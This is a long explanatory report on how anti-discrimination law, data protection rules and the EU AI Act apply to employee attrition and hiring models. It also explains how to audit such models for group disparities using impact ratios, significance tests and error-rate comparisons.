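Directive 2006/54 bans sex discrimination at work, with a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a man or a woman. Accurate statistics are no defence in EU law. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on actuarial data.

The directive's 1976 predecessor banned sex discrimination "by reference in particular to marital or family status", but the 2006 text dropped those words. An employer that marks down single men and single women equally therefore doesn't breach the directive by that alone, but one that counts marriage or children against only one sex does. In the German, Swiss and Austrian experiment, some employers seemed to avoid married women without children for part-time jobs. They would have had no defence if a court had found that they rejected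 the women for being married and childless.

Directive 2019/1158 also requires member states to ban worse treatment of workers because they asked for or took paternity, parental or carers' leave. A column for days of parental leave is therefore riskier than one for number of children, even though both indicate that someone is a parent. If the model raises a father's predicted chance of leaving because he took four months of parental leave, and he loses a promotion as a result, he has a claim without having to compare himself with women.

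### When a proxy is so exact that using it is direct discrimination

In Europe, an employer can try to justify any indirect discrimination but almost no direct discrimination by sex. Using a feature with a neutral name can still be direct discrimination.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council swimming pool in England gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners and had no wish to disadvantage men. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still ruled by three to two that this was direct sex discrimination. The majority held that the council's motive did not matter because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

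The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result that year in *Dekker v VJV-Centrum*. Elisabeth Dekker applied to be a training instructor in the Netherlands and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee considered her the best candidate, but the employer turned her down because its insurer would not cover her sickness benefit during maternity leave, and the employer said it couldn't afford both her and a replacement. The Court held that this was direct discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, and that the cost did not justify it. It made no difference that all the other candidates were women.

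The Court later applied the same reasoning to age and sexual orientation. In *Ingeniørforeningen i Danmark* (2010), Danish law denied severance pay to long-serving workers who could draw an employer's pension. The Court treated this as a difference based directly on age, because nobody could draw the pension before a minimum age. In *Hay v Crédit agricole* (2013), a French bank gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married. Frédéric Hay had entered a civil partnership with a man when same-sex couples in France couldn't marry, and the bank refused him both benefits. The Court found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, although the bank's rule mentioned only marriage.

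A proxy can be exact even if it covers only part of a protected group. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, but everyone who is refused a job for being pregnant can bring the same claim. Maternity leave is therefore the clearest example for an attrition model. A civil partnership from the years when only same-sex couples could form one in England and Wales is nearly as clear.

Most proxies match the protected trait much less closely. In the worked example from IBM's invented data, 26% of the employees without stock options were not single, so using that column would at most support a claim of indirect discrimination. A harder case is a boosted model that can predict sex correctly 99% of the time by combining 40 columns. No single column matches sex exactly, and the EU's Court of Justice has not decided whether using a near-perfect combination counts as direct discrimination.

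### Work permits and nationality

Directive 2000/78 and Directive 2000/43, which covers racial and ethnic origin, do not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. The free-movement rules separately protect EU citizens who move between member states. In *Angonese* (2000), a bank in Bolzano, Italy, accepted only a locally issued certificate as proof that applicants spoke Italian and German. The Court held that the ban on discrimination against workers from other member states binds private employers, and that the bank could not insist on that one certificate. An employer in Berlin would break this ban if it scored a French engineer with a model that marks down every foreign citizen.

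A work-permit column affects only people from outside the EU, and the equality directives don't cover discrimination by nationality. Those affected can argue that the column disadvantages their ethnic group, but *Jyske Finans* (2017) makes this difficult. A Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. The lender's policy applied to anyone born anywhere except the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The Court found no direct or indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnicity and a rule that affects people from many countries does not single out a particular group.

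A company can use the same defence for a permit column that affects Canadians and Indians alike, but the defence is weaker if nearly all its permit holders belong to one ethnic group. Permit holders who already have a job have a stronger claim than applicants. Under the EU's single-permit rules, many non-EU workers have a right to the same pay and working conditions as nationals, so a company that leaves them out of a retention bonus because their permits tie them to it may be breaking the law.

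### The proportionality test for an attrition model

If a neutral feature or model puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the employer can justify it only by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. The test dates from *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme.

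Suppose the warehouse company from the US example also uses its model in Rotterdam and again interviews 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men.

EU law has no four-fifths rule for showing disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court looked at a British rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet, an impact ratio of 0.89, and thought the gap did not seem large enough on its face. The gap at the warehouse, where the ratio is 0.6, probably is large enough.

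Women whom the model scores lower don't have to work out why. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody could explain the gap. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain it. This precedent is useful for anyone challenging a boosted model, because its hundreds of trees make its scores hard to explain.

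The company's stated aim is to reduce turnover. It should specify why, because the European Court of Justice held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) that an employer can't justify discrimination solely by the cost of avoiding it. Having only enough trainers for 20 recruits a month is a better reason than saving money.

**Appropriateness.** As in the US test, the company needs evidence that the scores predict who leaves this particular warehouse.

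**Necessity.** Unlike in the United States, the burden at this step is on the company, which has to prove that it needs this model. Suppose 160 of the 400 applicants would leave within a year. The table compares the original model with the version that ignores employment gaps:

| | Original model | Without employment gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Women interviewed | 60 | 88 |
| Men interviewed | 100 | 96 |
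| Future leavers rejected | 114 | 112 |
| Future stayers rejected | 126 | 104 |

Using employment gaps screens out two more leavers but also rejects 22 more people who would have stayed, so the company would struggle to argue that using them is necessary. A court could also ask whether the company had tried to reduce turnover in other ways, for instance with more predictable shifts.

**Balance.** Even a necessary method can do too much harm for what it achieves. The revised model still rejects 104 people who would have stayed, nearly as many as the leavers it correctly identifies. The company would have a stronger case if it used the scores to decide whom to interview first and did not reject anyone on the scores alone.

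This test gives employers little certainty in advance. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* describes it as an open-ended standard whose result depends on all the circumstances. A more basic problem, according to the paper, is that indirect discrimination can stay hidden from the victim and even from the organisation.

Courts have partly dealt with this through the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company's pay system was so opaque that women couldn't tell why they earned less than men on average. The Court held that the company had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Job applicants have a harder time getting such averages. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, though a court may hold a refusal to give any information against the employer.

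### The Deliveroo ruling

In December 2020, a court in Bologna applied the ban on indirect discrimination to a score used to rank workers. The food delivery company Deliveroo had ranked its riders by reliability and by how often they worked at peak times. Riders with the best scores could book the following week's shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when many of the good shifts had gone. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled less than 24 hours before it.

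The system treated an absence the same way whether the rider had overslept, was ill or was on strike. Three trade unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike, and the court agreed that it was indirect discrimination. The court counted trade union membership and activity as a form of belief, which Italian equality law protects. Deliveroo made exceptions for accidents at work and faults in its own app, so it could have made others. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000, although it had already stopped using the system.

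This was one first-instance judgment, and the court did not examine the program's code. Deliveroo lost largely because it could not justify the effect of its rules. The ruling is still a warning about columns such as "absences in the past year" in an attrition model. If the count includes days spent caring for a sick child, days in hospital and strike days, the employer needs a reason for treating them like unexplained absences.

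### Groups that the law does not name

The riders could point to a protected characteristic, but a model can also group people in ways that no statute covers. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* gives the example of Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, as in 4A. A hiring model might favour applicants who use a certain web browser. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes don't apply if a system creates a class unrelated to any protected characteristic, even though the result may be unfair and deepen social inequality.

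One reply is that the ban on indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effect, whatever the group is called. If a browser's users are mostly young, rejecting applicants who don't use it disadvantages older people, and the employer has to justify it. This reply works well for the features discussed here, since almost any grouping based on marriage, children, age and permits will correlate to some degree with age, sex or ethnic origin. It doesn't help people whose group is unrelated to all three.

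It seems more practical for employment law to keep a closed list of protected grounds and require employers to show that every influential feature in a model has something to do with the job. An open list could help workers who are disadvantaged on grounds the law doesn't name, but it would leave employers unsure which of a model's hundreds of distinctions they had to justify. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list, which bans discrimination on any ground "such as" sex or race and ends with "other status". But the Convention binds states, and a worker can't normally sue a private employer under it.

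EU law has another gap where two protected characteristics combine. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, wanted a survivor's pension for his male partner. The pension scheme required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60, but Ireland had no civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60. Only older gay employees were in this position. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation and refused to recognise a new category of discrimination combining the two. A 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises combinations of sex with another protected ground, but only in pay cases. It could help older women denied a retention bonus by a model.

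The hypothetical model flagged mothers three times as often as fathers. Both groups have children and differ only in sex, so a court can treat the case as ordinary sex discrimination despite this gap.

### Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects people for being married or in a civil partnership, but not for being single, divorced or widowed. If the employer in the first example gives retention bonuses to staff with high attrition scores, the married analyst misses out and can complain of marriage discrimination. If the employer uses the same model on applicants, the single analyst misses out but can't complain on that ground, and would have to show that the model also discriminates by age, sex or sexual orientation.

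The act doesn't list parenthood either, but mothers can claim indirect sex discrimination. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care* (2021), an NHS trust dismissed a community nurse, a mother of three, who couldn't work flexible weekend shifts. The appeal tribunal held that judges should accept without proof that women do more childcare than men and so find such shifts harder. Mothers who challenge a model that penalises limited availability may therefore not need statistics to show this.

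Unlike the EU directives, Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, but immigration status is not the same as nationality. In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), employers had badly mistreated Nigerian domestic workers whose visas left them vulnerable. The Supreme Court held that this was not direct race discrimination, because the employers had exploited the women's visa status, which many other foreigners in Britain did not share.

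Indirect discrimination is the better legal category for a work-permit column. In *Osborne Clarke Services v Purohit* (2009), a law firm refused to consider applicants for trainee posts who needed a work permit. The appeal tribunal upheld a finding that this was unjustified indirect race discrimination. British employers therefore have less freedom than American ones to reject everyone who needs sponsorship, though they must still turn down people who can't legally do the job.

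### Places that protect these features by name

Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore list marital status and some form of family responsibility in their statutes.

| | Marital status | Children or care duties | Age | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directives | Not listed | Only people who ask for or take family leave | Yes | No; separate rules for EU citizens |
| Britain | Married people and civil partners | Not listed, apart from pregnancy and maternity | Yes | Yes |
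| Ireland | Yes, including single people | Parents of under-18s and some carers | Yes | Yes |
| Hong Kong | Yes, including single people | Carers of close family members | No | No |
| Singapore (not yet in force when passed) | Yes | Caregiving responsibilities | Yes | Yes, but employers may prefer citizens and permanent residents |

Hong Kong's Family Status Discrimination Ordinance has applied to employers since 1997. It defines family status as responsibility for the care of an immediate family member, regardless of how many children the employee has. It therefore protects an employee who looks after a parent but may not protect one whose three children have grown up and left home. A separate ordinance covers sex, marital status and pregnancy, but Hong Kong has no statute against age discrimination. An employer could therefore openly use age in its model but would have to justify using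 marriage as a proxy for age.

Singapore's parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act in January 2025 and a second law, on resolving disputes, in November 2025. At that time, the government expected both to take effect by the end of 2027. Employers with fewer than 25 staff will be exempt at first. The act targets decisions made because of a protected characteristic and has no general ban on indirect discrimination. An employer in Singapore that deletes marital status from its model but keeps stock options could therefore comply with the act, while an employer using the same model in Ireland would still have to justify it.

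### Data protection rules

In the EU, an employer also needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to put a feature into a model. The GDPR applies as soon as the employer uses the data, even if no one is treated worse in a way that would trigger discrimination law.

The regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. If a model identifies 70 of 100 leavers without using the number of children and 71 when using it, the employer will struggle to show that it needs that information. The employer must also respect the purpose for which it collected the data, so it is hard to justify reusing details of children from a health plan. Asking employees for consent rarely solves the problem, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

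The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. None of the four features is on the list. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that age and gender are not special categories. But a feature can reveal something that is on the list. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court held that the stricter rules cover publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner, because the name can disclose sexual orientation. The rules probably don't apply when an employer stores "married", but they may when it stores the spouse's first name. Records of leave are health data if they reveal a pregnancy.

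Article 22 applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting an applicant. An employer can rely on a few exceptions, including explicit consent, but normally has to offer human review. As with Austria's AMS model, disputes are often about whether a person really makes the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A vendor whose score largely determines who gets an interview could be in the same position.

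People subject to such decisions can also ask how they were made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of how the system had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. An employer could do this with the check described earlier, by changing "single" to "married" and running the model again, though this would also give the applicant evidence for a discrimination claim.

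The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of Article 22, so employers there have more freedom to automate decisions that don't involve special-category data, provided they offer safeguards such as human review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, so employers should check the current text before relying on it.

### The EU AI Act

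The AI Act classifies many employment systems as high-risk and places duties on the companies that make and use them. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause. Discrimination law and the GDPR still apply.

A hiring model that scores or filters applicants is high-risk. The Commission's non-binding draft guidelines give the example of a background-check tool that flags "unexplained employment gaps". The tool is high-risk even if a person formally reviews each file, because in practice the flags influence who advances.

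The guidelines' employment examples don't include an attrition model, but their definitions cover some uses of one. The definitions include decisions about pay, and a manager who relies heavily on a score counts as using the system to decide. Failures to act also count, so withholding a retention bonus because of a low score would probably be covered. Refusing an optional training course might not be, unless the course affects promotion or pay. The act's exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, and estimating each employee's chance of leaving is profiling. A forecast of resignations by department is much less likely to be high-risk.

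Employers with simple models also face uncertainty about whether those models count as AI. Earlier Commission guidelines suggested that some uses of logistic regression fall outside the definition, but did not make clear whether those uses include scoring people. The equality directives and the GDPR apply to such a model either way.

The company that develops a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, check its training data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify how to detect and correct bias. An employer that uses the system has to assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. The employer also has to tell applicants that it is using the system. An employer that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

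These duties apply to a model that a private employer starts using before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Adding marital status to the inputs might well count as a significant change. Retraining the same model every year on new records may not, so an employer could keep using an old model for a long time without having to meet the new standard.

The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR restricts. Article 10(5) of the original act, which van Bekkum (2025) examined in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to employers that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

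An employer can rely on Article 4a only if it cannot test for bias effectively with other data, including anonymous or synthetic records. It must restrict and document access to the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also must not share the data with other parties, which could make it difficult to bring in an outside auditor. Age, sex, marital status and number of children are in themselves ordinary personal data, so an employer can use them to test its model under the GDPR's general rules without relying on Article 4a.

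## Measuring the effect on each group

In American and European law, a claim of indirect discrimination starts with evidence that one group does worse than another. An employer can look for that evidence with an audit, which compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome and how often the model is wrong about its members. The result depends heavily on which decision the auditor measures and who is in the data.

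### Fixing the decision

The auditor first decides which outcome is favourable. In hiring this is usually obvious, but with an attrition model it depends on what managers do with the employees it flags. Say a model flags 10% of men and 5% of women as likely leavers. If flagged employees get a retention bonus, women get the favourable outcome half as often as men, an impact ratio of 0.5. If flagged employees lose a training course, the favourable outcome is not being flagged, which applies to 90% of men and 95% of women. The men's ratio is then 0.95, close to parity, even though men are twice as likely to lose the course. When a penalty is rare, the auditor should compare the penalty rates as well.

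The auditor also has to measure the decisions, not just the predictions behind them. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) describes a simplified employment service that can offer a support programme to 40% of jobseekers. In this example, 60% of women and 20% of other jobseekers have care duties, which make long unemployment more likely. Under a rule modelled on Flemish practice, everyone with care duties gets a place. Under a rule modelled on Austrian practice, women with either care duties or little education, but not both, have a 66% chance of a place, and women with both have no chance. The two rules use the same predictions, so checking only the predictions for fairness would not reveal this difference. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), Kern, Bach and colleagues used German jobseekers' records and found that different ways of turning predictions into classifications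 had very different consequences for fairness.

For the same reason, the audit should use the cut-off that the employer uses. For tools that only give a score, New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio between the two shares is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that the median test ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores, and show that it can fail on real recruitment data. They make the same objection to an earlier version of the rules, which compared average scores.

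### Getting the protected data

The auditor next needs each person's age, sex and other protected characteristics, within the legal limits on processing sensitive data. Personnel files usually contain age, sex and marital status for current staff. This data is harder to get for applicants, because some of the laws that protect them also restrict questions about marriage and children. The employer can instead use a voluntary survey and keep the answers from recruiters.

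American employers may soon have less reason to keep such data. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers summarise the race and sex of their staff, and the related record-keeping duties. An employer that stopped recording this information would find it harder to detect discrimination or defend itself against a claim.

People who don't answer voluntary surveys may differ from those who do. In a hypothetical audit, 48 of 80 applicants under 40 advanced (60%), as did 44 of 80 aged 40 or over (55%), so the ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's was 0.92. Another 40 applicants gave no age, and only 10 of them advanced. If all 40 were in the older group, its rate would fall to 45% and the ratio to 0.75. If all 40 were in the younger group, the older group would have the higher rate. An audit should report how many people have no recorded group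 and how many of them advanced, so that readers can calculate this range.

### Impact ratios and chance

A hiring model advances 60 of 100 applicants under 40 and 42 of 100 aged 40 or over. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, so the impact ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here p is 102/200 = 0.51 and z is 0.18/0.071, or about 2.5. If age made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would arise about 1% of the time. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow US guidance and count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96, which corresponds to a 5% chance.

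| Under 40 | 40 or over | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.27 to 1.66 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

With 10 applicants in each group, the ratio looks slightly worse, but z is only 0.9, so the data are compatible with either a severe disadvantage or a large advantage for older applicants. This result doesn't show that the model is fair, and the employer needs more data. If the rates stayed the same, about 50 applicants in each group would be enough for z to reach 1.96. In the third row, by contrast, the gap is almost certainly real but small.

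Under the US guidelines, as reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere may help. The four-fifths rule refers only to race, sex and ethnic groups, so for age or marital status it is only a convenient benchmark.

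The EEOC is preparing to withdraw these guidelines. The agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not repeal Title VII's ban on indirect discrimination, and the calculation would remain useful evidence.

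Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one result beyond 1.96 is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduces these false alarms. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list, and keeps every result up to that point. The correction can also discard real gaps, so it makes sense to publish the results both with and without it.

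### Combinations that separate audits miss

A hypothetical model selects people from four groups of equal size at these rates:

| | Married | Single | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Women | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Both together | 40% | 50% | 45% |

The ratio of selection rates is 1.0 in an audit by sex and 0.8 in an audit by marital status, which just meets the four-fifths threshold. But the model selects married women half as often as single women. Being married raises a man's chance of selection and lowers a woman's, so pooling the sexes hides most of the effect. With 100 people in each group, the difference between married and single women has a z-score of 4.3, far larger than chance would normally produce.

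Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, three marital statuses, four age bands and a yes/no entry for children make 48 groups, so a company with 1,000 employees would have an average of about 21 people in each. A better approach is to choose a few combinations before looking at the results. These should include sex with children and sex with marital status, given the hiring experiments and the court rulings on mothers and married women. Sex with age is also a sensible choice.

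Small groups can also drop out of an official audit, because New York City lets auditors leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists combinations of race and sex that fall below this share of the city's population. An employer can at least publish the counts for such groups and combine them over several years.

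### Why equal selection rates and equal error rates conflict

Selection rates do not measure whether the model's predictions were correct, so the auditor calculates two further rates for each group. In an attrition model, the true positive rate is the share of leavers whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of stayers whom it flags. The equalised-odds difference is the larger of the between-group gaps in these two rates, as in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025).

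Imagine a model with identical error rates for younger and older staff, in a company where younger people leave three times as often:

| | Younger staff | Older staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leavers | 300 | 100 |
| Leavers flagged | 210 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| Stayers flagged | 140 (20%) | 180 (20%) |
| Everyone flagged | 350 (35%) | 250 (25%) |
| Share of flagged people who leave | 60% | 28% |

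The equalised-odds difference is zero, but if flagged employees get a bonus, the impact ratio for older staff is 25/35 = 0.71. The reason is that the share of a group that a model flags depends on the group's leaving rate b:

share flagged = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both are the same for two groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

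gap in share flagged = (TPR − FPR) × (b₁ − b₂)

In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups leave at the same rate or the model flags stayers as often as leavers, which would make the model useless.

The company could flag another 100 older employees to bring both groups to 35%. If 10 of them were leavers and 90 were stayers, the share of older employees flagged would rise to 80% of leavers and 30% of stayers, and the equalised-odds difference would be 10 points. The last row of the table shows another conflict, because even with equal error rates, a flagged older employee is less than half as likely to leave as a flagged younger one. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reviews formal proofs that several fairness measures can't all hold at once.

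The choice between measures depends partly on why the leaving rates differ. If younger staff leave more because they have more job offers, it may be reasonable to flag more of them. If women leave more because the company passes them over for promotion, comparing error rates tests only whether the model predicts departures equally well for both sexes and does not account for the treatment that causes the difference.

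### Measures for retention offers and for hiring

The true positive rate is the most useful measure for retention offers, because the company eventually learns who left, and errors do most harm to people who would have stayed for a bonus but never got an offer. In the example, leavers of both ages have the same 70% chance of an offer. The company should still report the ratio of 0.71, because the law may require it to justify the difference. If managers withhold training from flagged staff, the false positive rate matters more, because the people harmed are those who miss a course although they had no plans to leave.

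Successful retention offers distort these rates. If bonuses persuade half of the 70 flagged older leavers to stay, the records contain 65 older leavers, of whom the model flagged 35, a true positive rate of 54%. If bonuses persuade only a tenth of the 210 flagged younger leavers to stay, their recorded rate is 68%. The recorded rates differ by 14 points, although the model's predictions were equally good for both groups. To avoid this, the company can calculate error rates on records from before it made any offers, or on a random group of employees whom it scores without acting on the scores.

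In hiring, the impact ratio has to be the first measure, because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* agrees that this makes the ratio practical but calls it limited and misleading on its own. For instance, a model could advance half the men and half the women, choosing the men by their qualifications and the women at random. The ratio would be 1.0, but many well-qualified women would lose their places to less qualified women.

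An employer can partly check for this by comparing how well the scores predict performance or length of service among the men and women it hired. The comparison leaves out everyone the model rejected, so it can't establish the true error rates. An employer able to accept the risk could also advance a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores and see how they do.

### Repeating the audit for each job

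An average over many jobs can hide large gaps within individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model for each position either recommends them or doesn't. Employers typically reject applicants the model doesn't recommend.

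Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also analyzed separately each of the 772 positions with at least 30 applicants who had given their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of these positions (17.6%), or in 10.6% after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that still showed adverse impact after the correction. These gaps arose even though the games don't ask about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model.

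For Hispanic applicants, the correction cut the share of positions with an apparent gap from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of those gaps could be false alarms. The researchers say the uncorrected figures may still matter because an agency can choose to investigate the employers with the worst results. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and the data do not include the employers' final decisions.

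Among people who applied for ten positions screened by the same vendor, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. A single employer's audit would not reveal this effect of sharing a vendor.

### Repeating the audit at each stage

Small gaps compound when a hiring process has several stages. If older applicants' impact ratio is 0.85 at the CV screen, at the online test and at the interview, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61, which fails it. The employer therefore needs to audit the final result as well as each stage. Auditing the final result alone isn't enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory stage.

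In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process that Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, uses to find candidates for employers. An analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

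Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were much less even:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Minimum salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |

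Age and sex also interacted. Women were shortlisted less often than men in every age group, with the lowest ratio, 0.77, among candidates aged 46 to 55. With men and women combined, that age group had the highest shortlisting rate, so an audit by age alone would suggest that the agency favoured older people.

People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, were absent from the data at every stage. An impact ratio can't reveal this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with an official labour-force survey. An employer can similarly compare its applicants with the local workforce in the relevant occupation.

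The audit can't show why they were missing. The agency may have failed to register them, analysts may have used TalentClue's age filter, which leaves no record, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. Because they were completely absent from almost half a million pairings, a rule in the registration system or the data preparation seems more likely than many analysts' separate choices.

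In the Barcelona data, one person can appear in many pairings, so the records are not independent and the published significance tests probably make the gaps look more certain than they are. About 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. No record includes qualifications or work experience, so the audit can't show whether men and women on the same search were equally suitable. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting rates fell for everyone, so the result depends on which year is audited.

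Country of origin is the audit's closest proxy for work-permit status. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates and 6.48% of those from outside the EU, a ratio of 0.63. However, 14.5% of records lack a country of origin, and there are no data on language skills. The audit also lists 242 non-EU candidates, with 0.077% of them reaching employers, but one person out of 242 would be 0.4%, so the two figures must count different things or one of them is wrong.

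The audit includes no information on marriage or children. Women's lower rate for full-time jobs could reflect analysts' doubts about mothers' availability, or differences in experience that are missing from the data.

### An audit of models built on IBM's file

For *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan audited only the models. He ran seven automated modelling tools, which choose and tune a model with little help from the user, on six HR datasets and compared the results by group. On IBM's invented attrition file, he reported these gaps between women and men:

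| Tool | Gap in share flagged | Gap in share of leavers found | Reported equalised-odds difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 1.2 points | 0.0 points | 0.045 | Fair |
| FLAML | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.038 | Fair |
| PyCaret | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | 0.067 | Fair |
| DataRobot | 1.9 points | 2.9 points | 0.046 | Fair |
| RapidMiner | 0.1 points | 5.5 points | 0.063 | Partially biased |
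| H2O | 4.0 points | 0.3 points | 0.134 | Partially biased |
| Dataiku | 5.1 points | 9.4 points | 0.175 | Highly biased |

The biggest weakness is the choice to compare results by gender. Gender has almost no association with any other column in this file, so gaps were least likely there. The comparison includes no results by age or marital status, although the file contains both and single employees leave about twice as often as married ones. A tool judged "fair" this way could still flag most single employees.

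AutoGluon identified every leaver and FLAML about 98% of them, which is implausibly good for records that a model hasn't seen. The published steps don't mention a separate test set. If the tools made predictions for their own training records, their error rates are a poor guide to the errors they would make for next year's staff.

The equalised-odds difference is usually defined as the larger of two gaps between groups, one among leavers and one among stayers, but Narayanan's worked example adds them together. If he did the same for the IBM file, Dataiku's score of 0.175 is the sum of a 9.4-point gap for leavers and an 8.1-point gap for stayers. The usual definition would give 0.094, just within his limit of 0.10 for a fair result. Dataiku would still fail on another of his measures, the share of flagged people who really leave, which differed by 23 points between the sexes.

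Chance could also explain the ranking. A typical test set, one fifth of this file, contains 47 leavers. If 18 of them are women, correctly identifying one more woman raises the women's true positive rate by almost 6 points, which is more than the gap for most of these tools.

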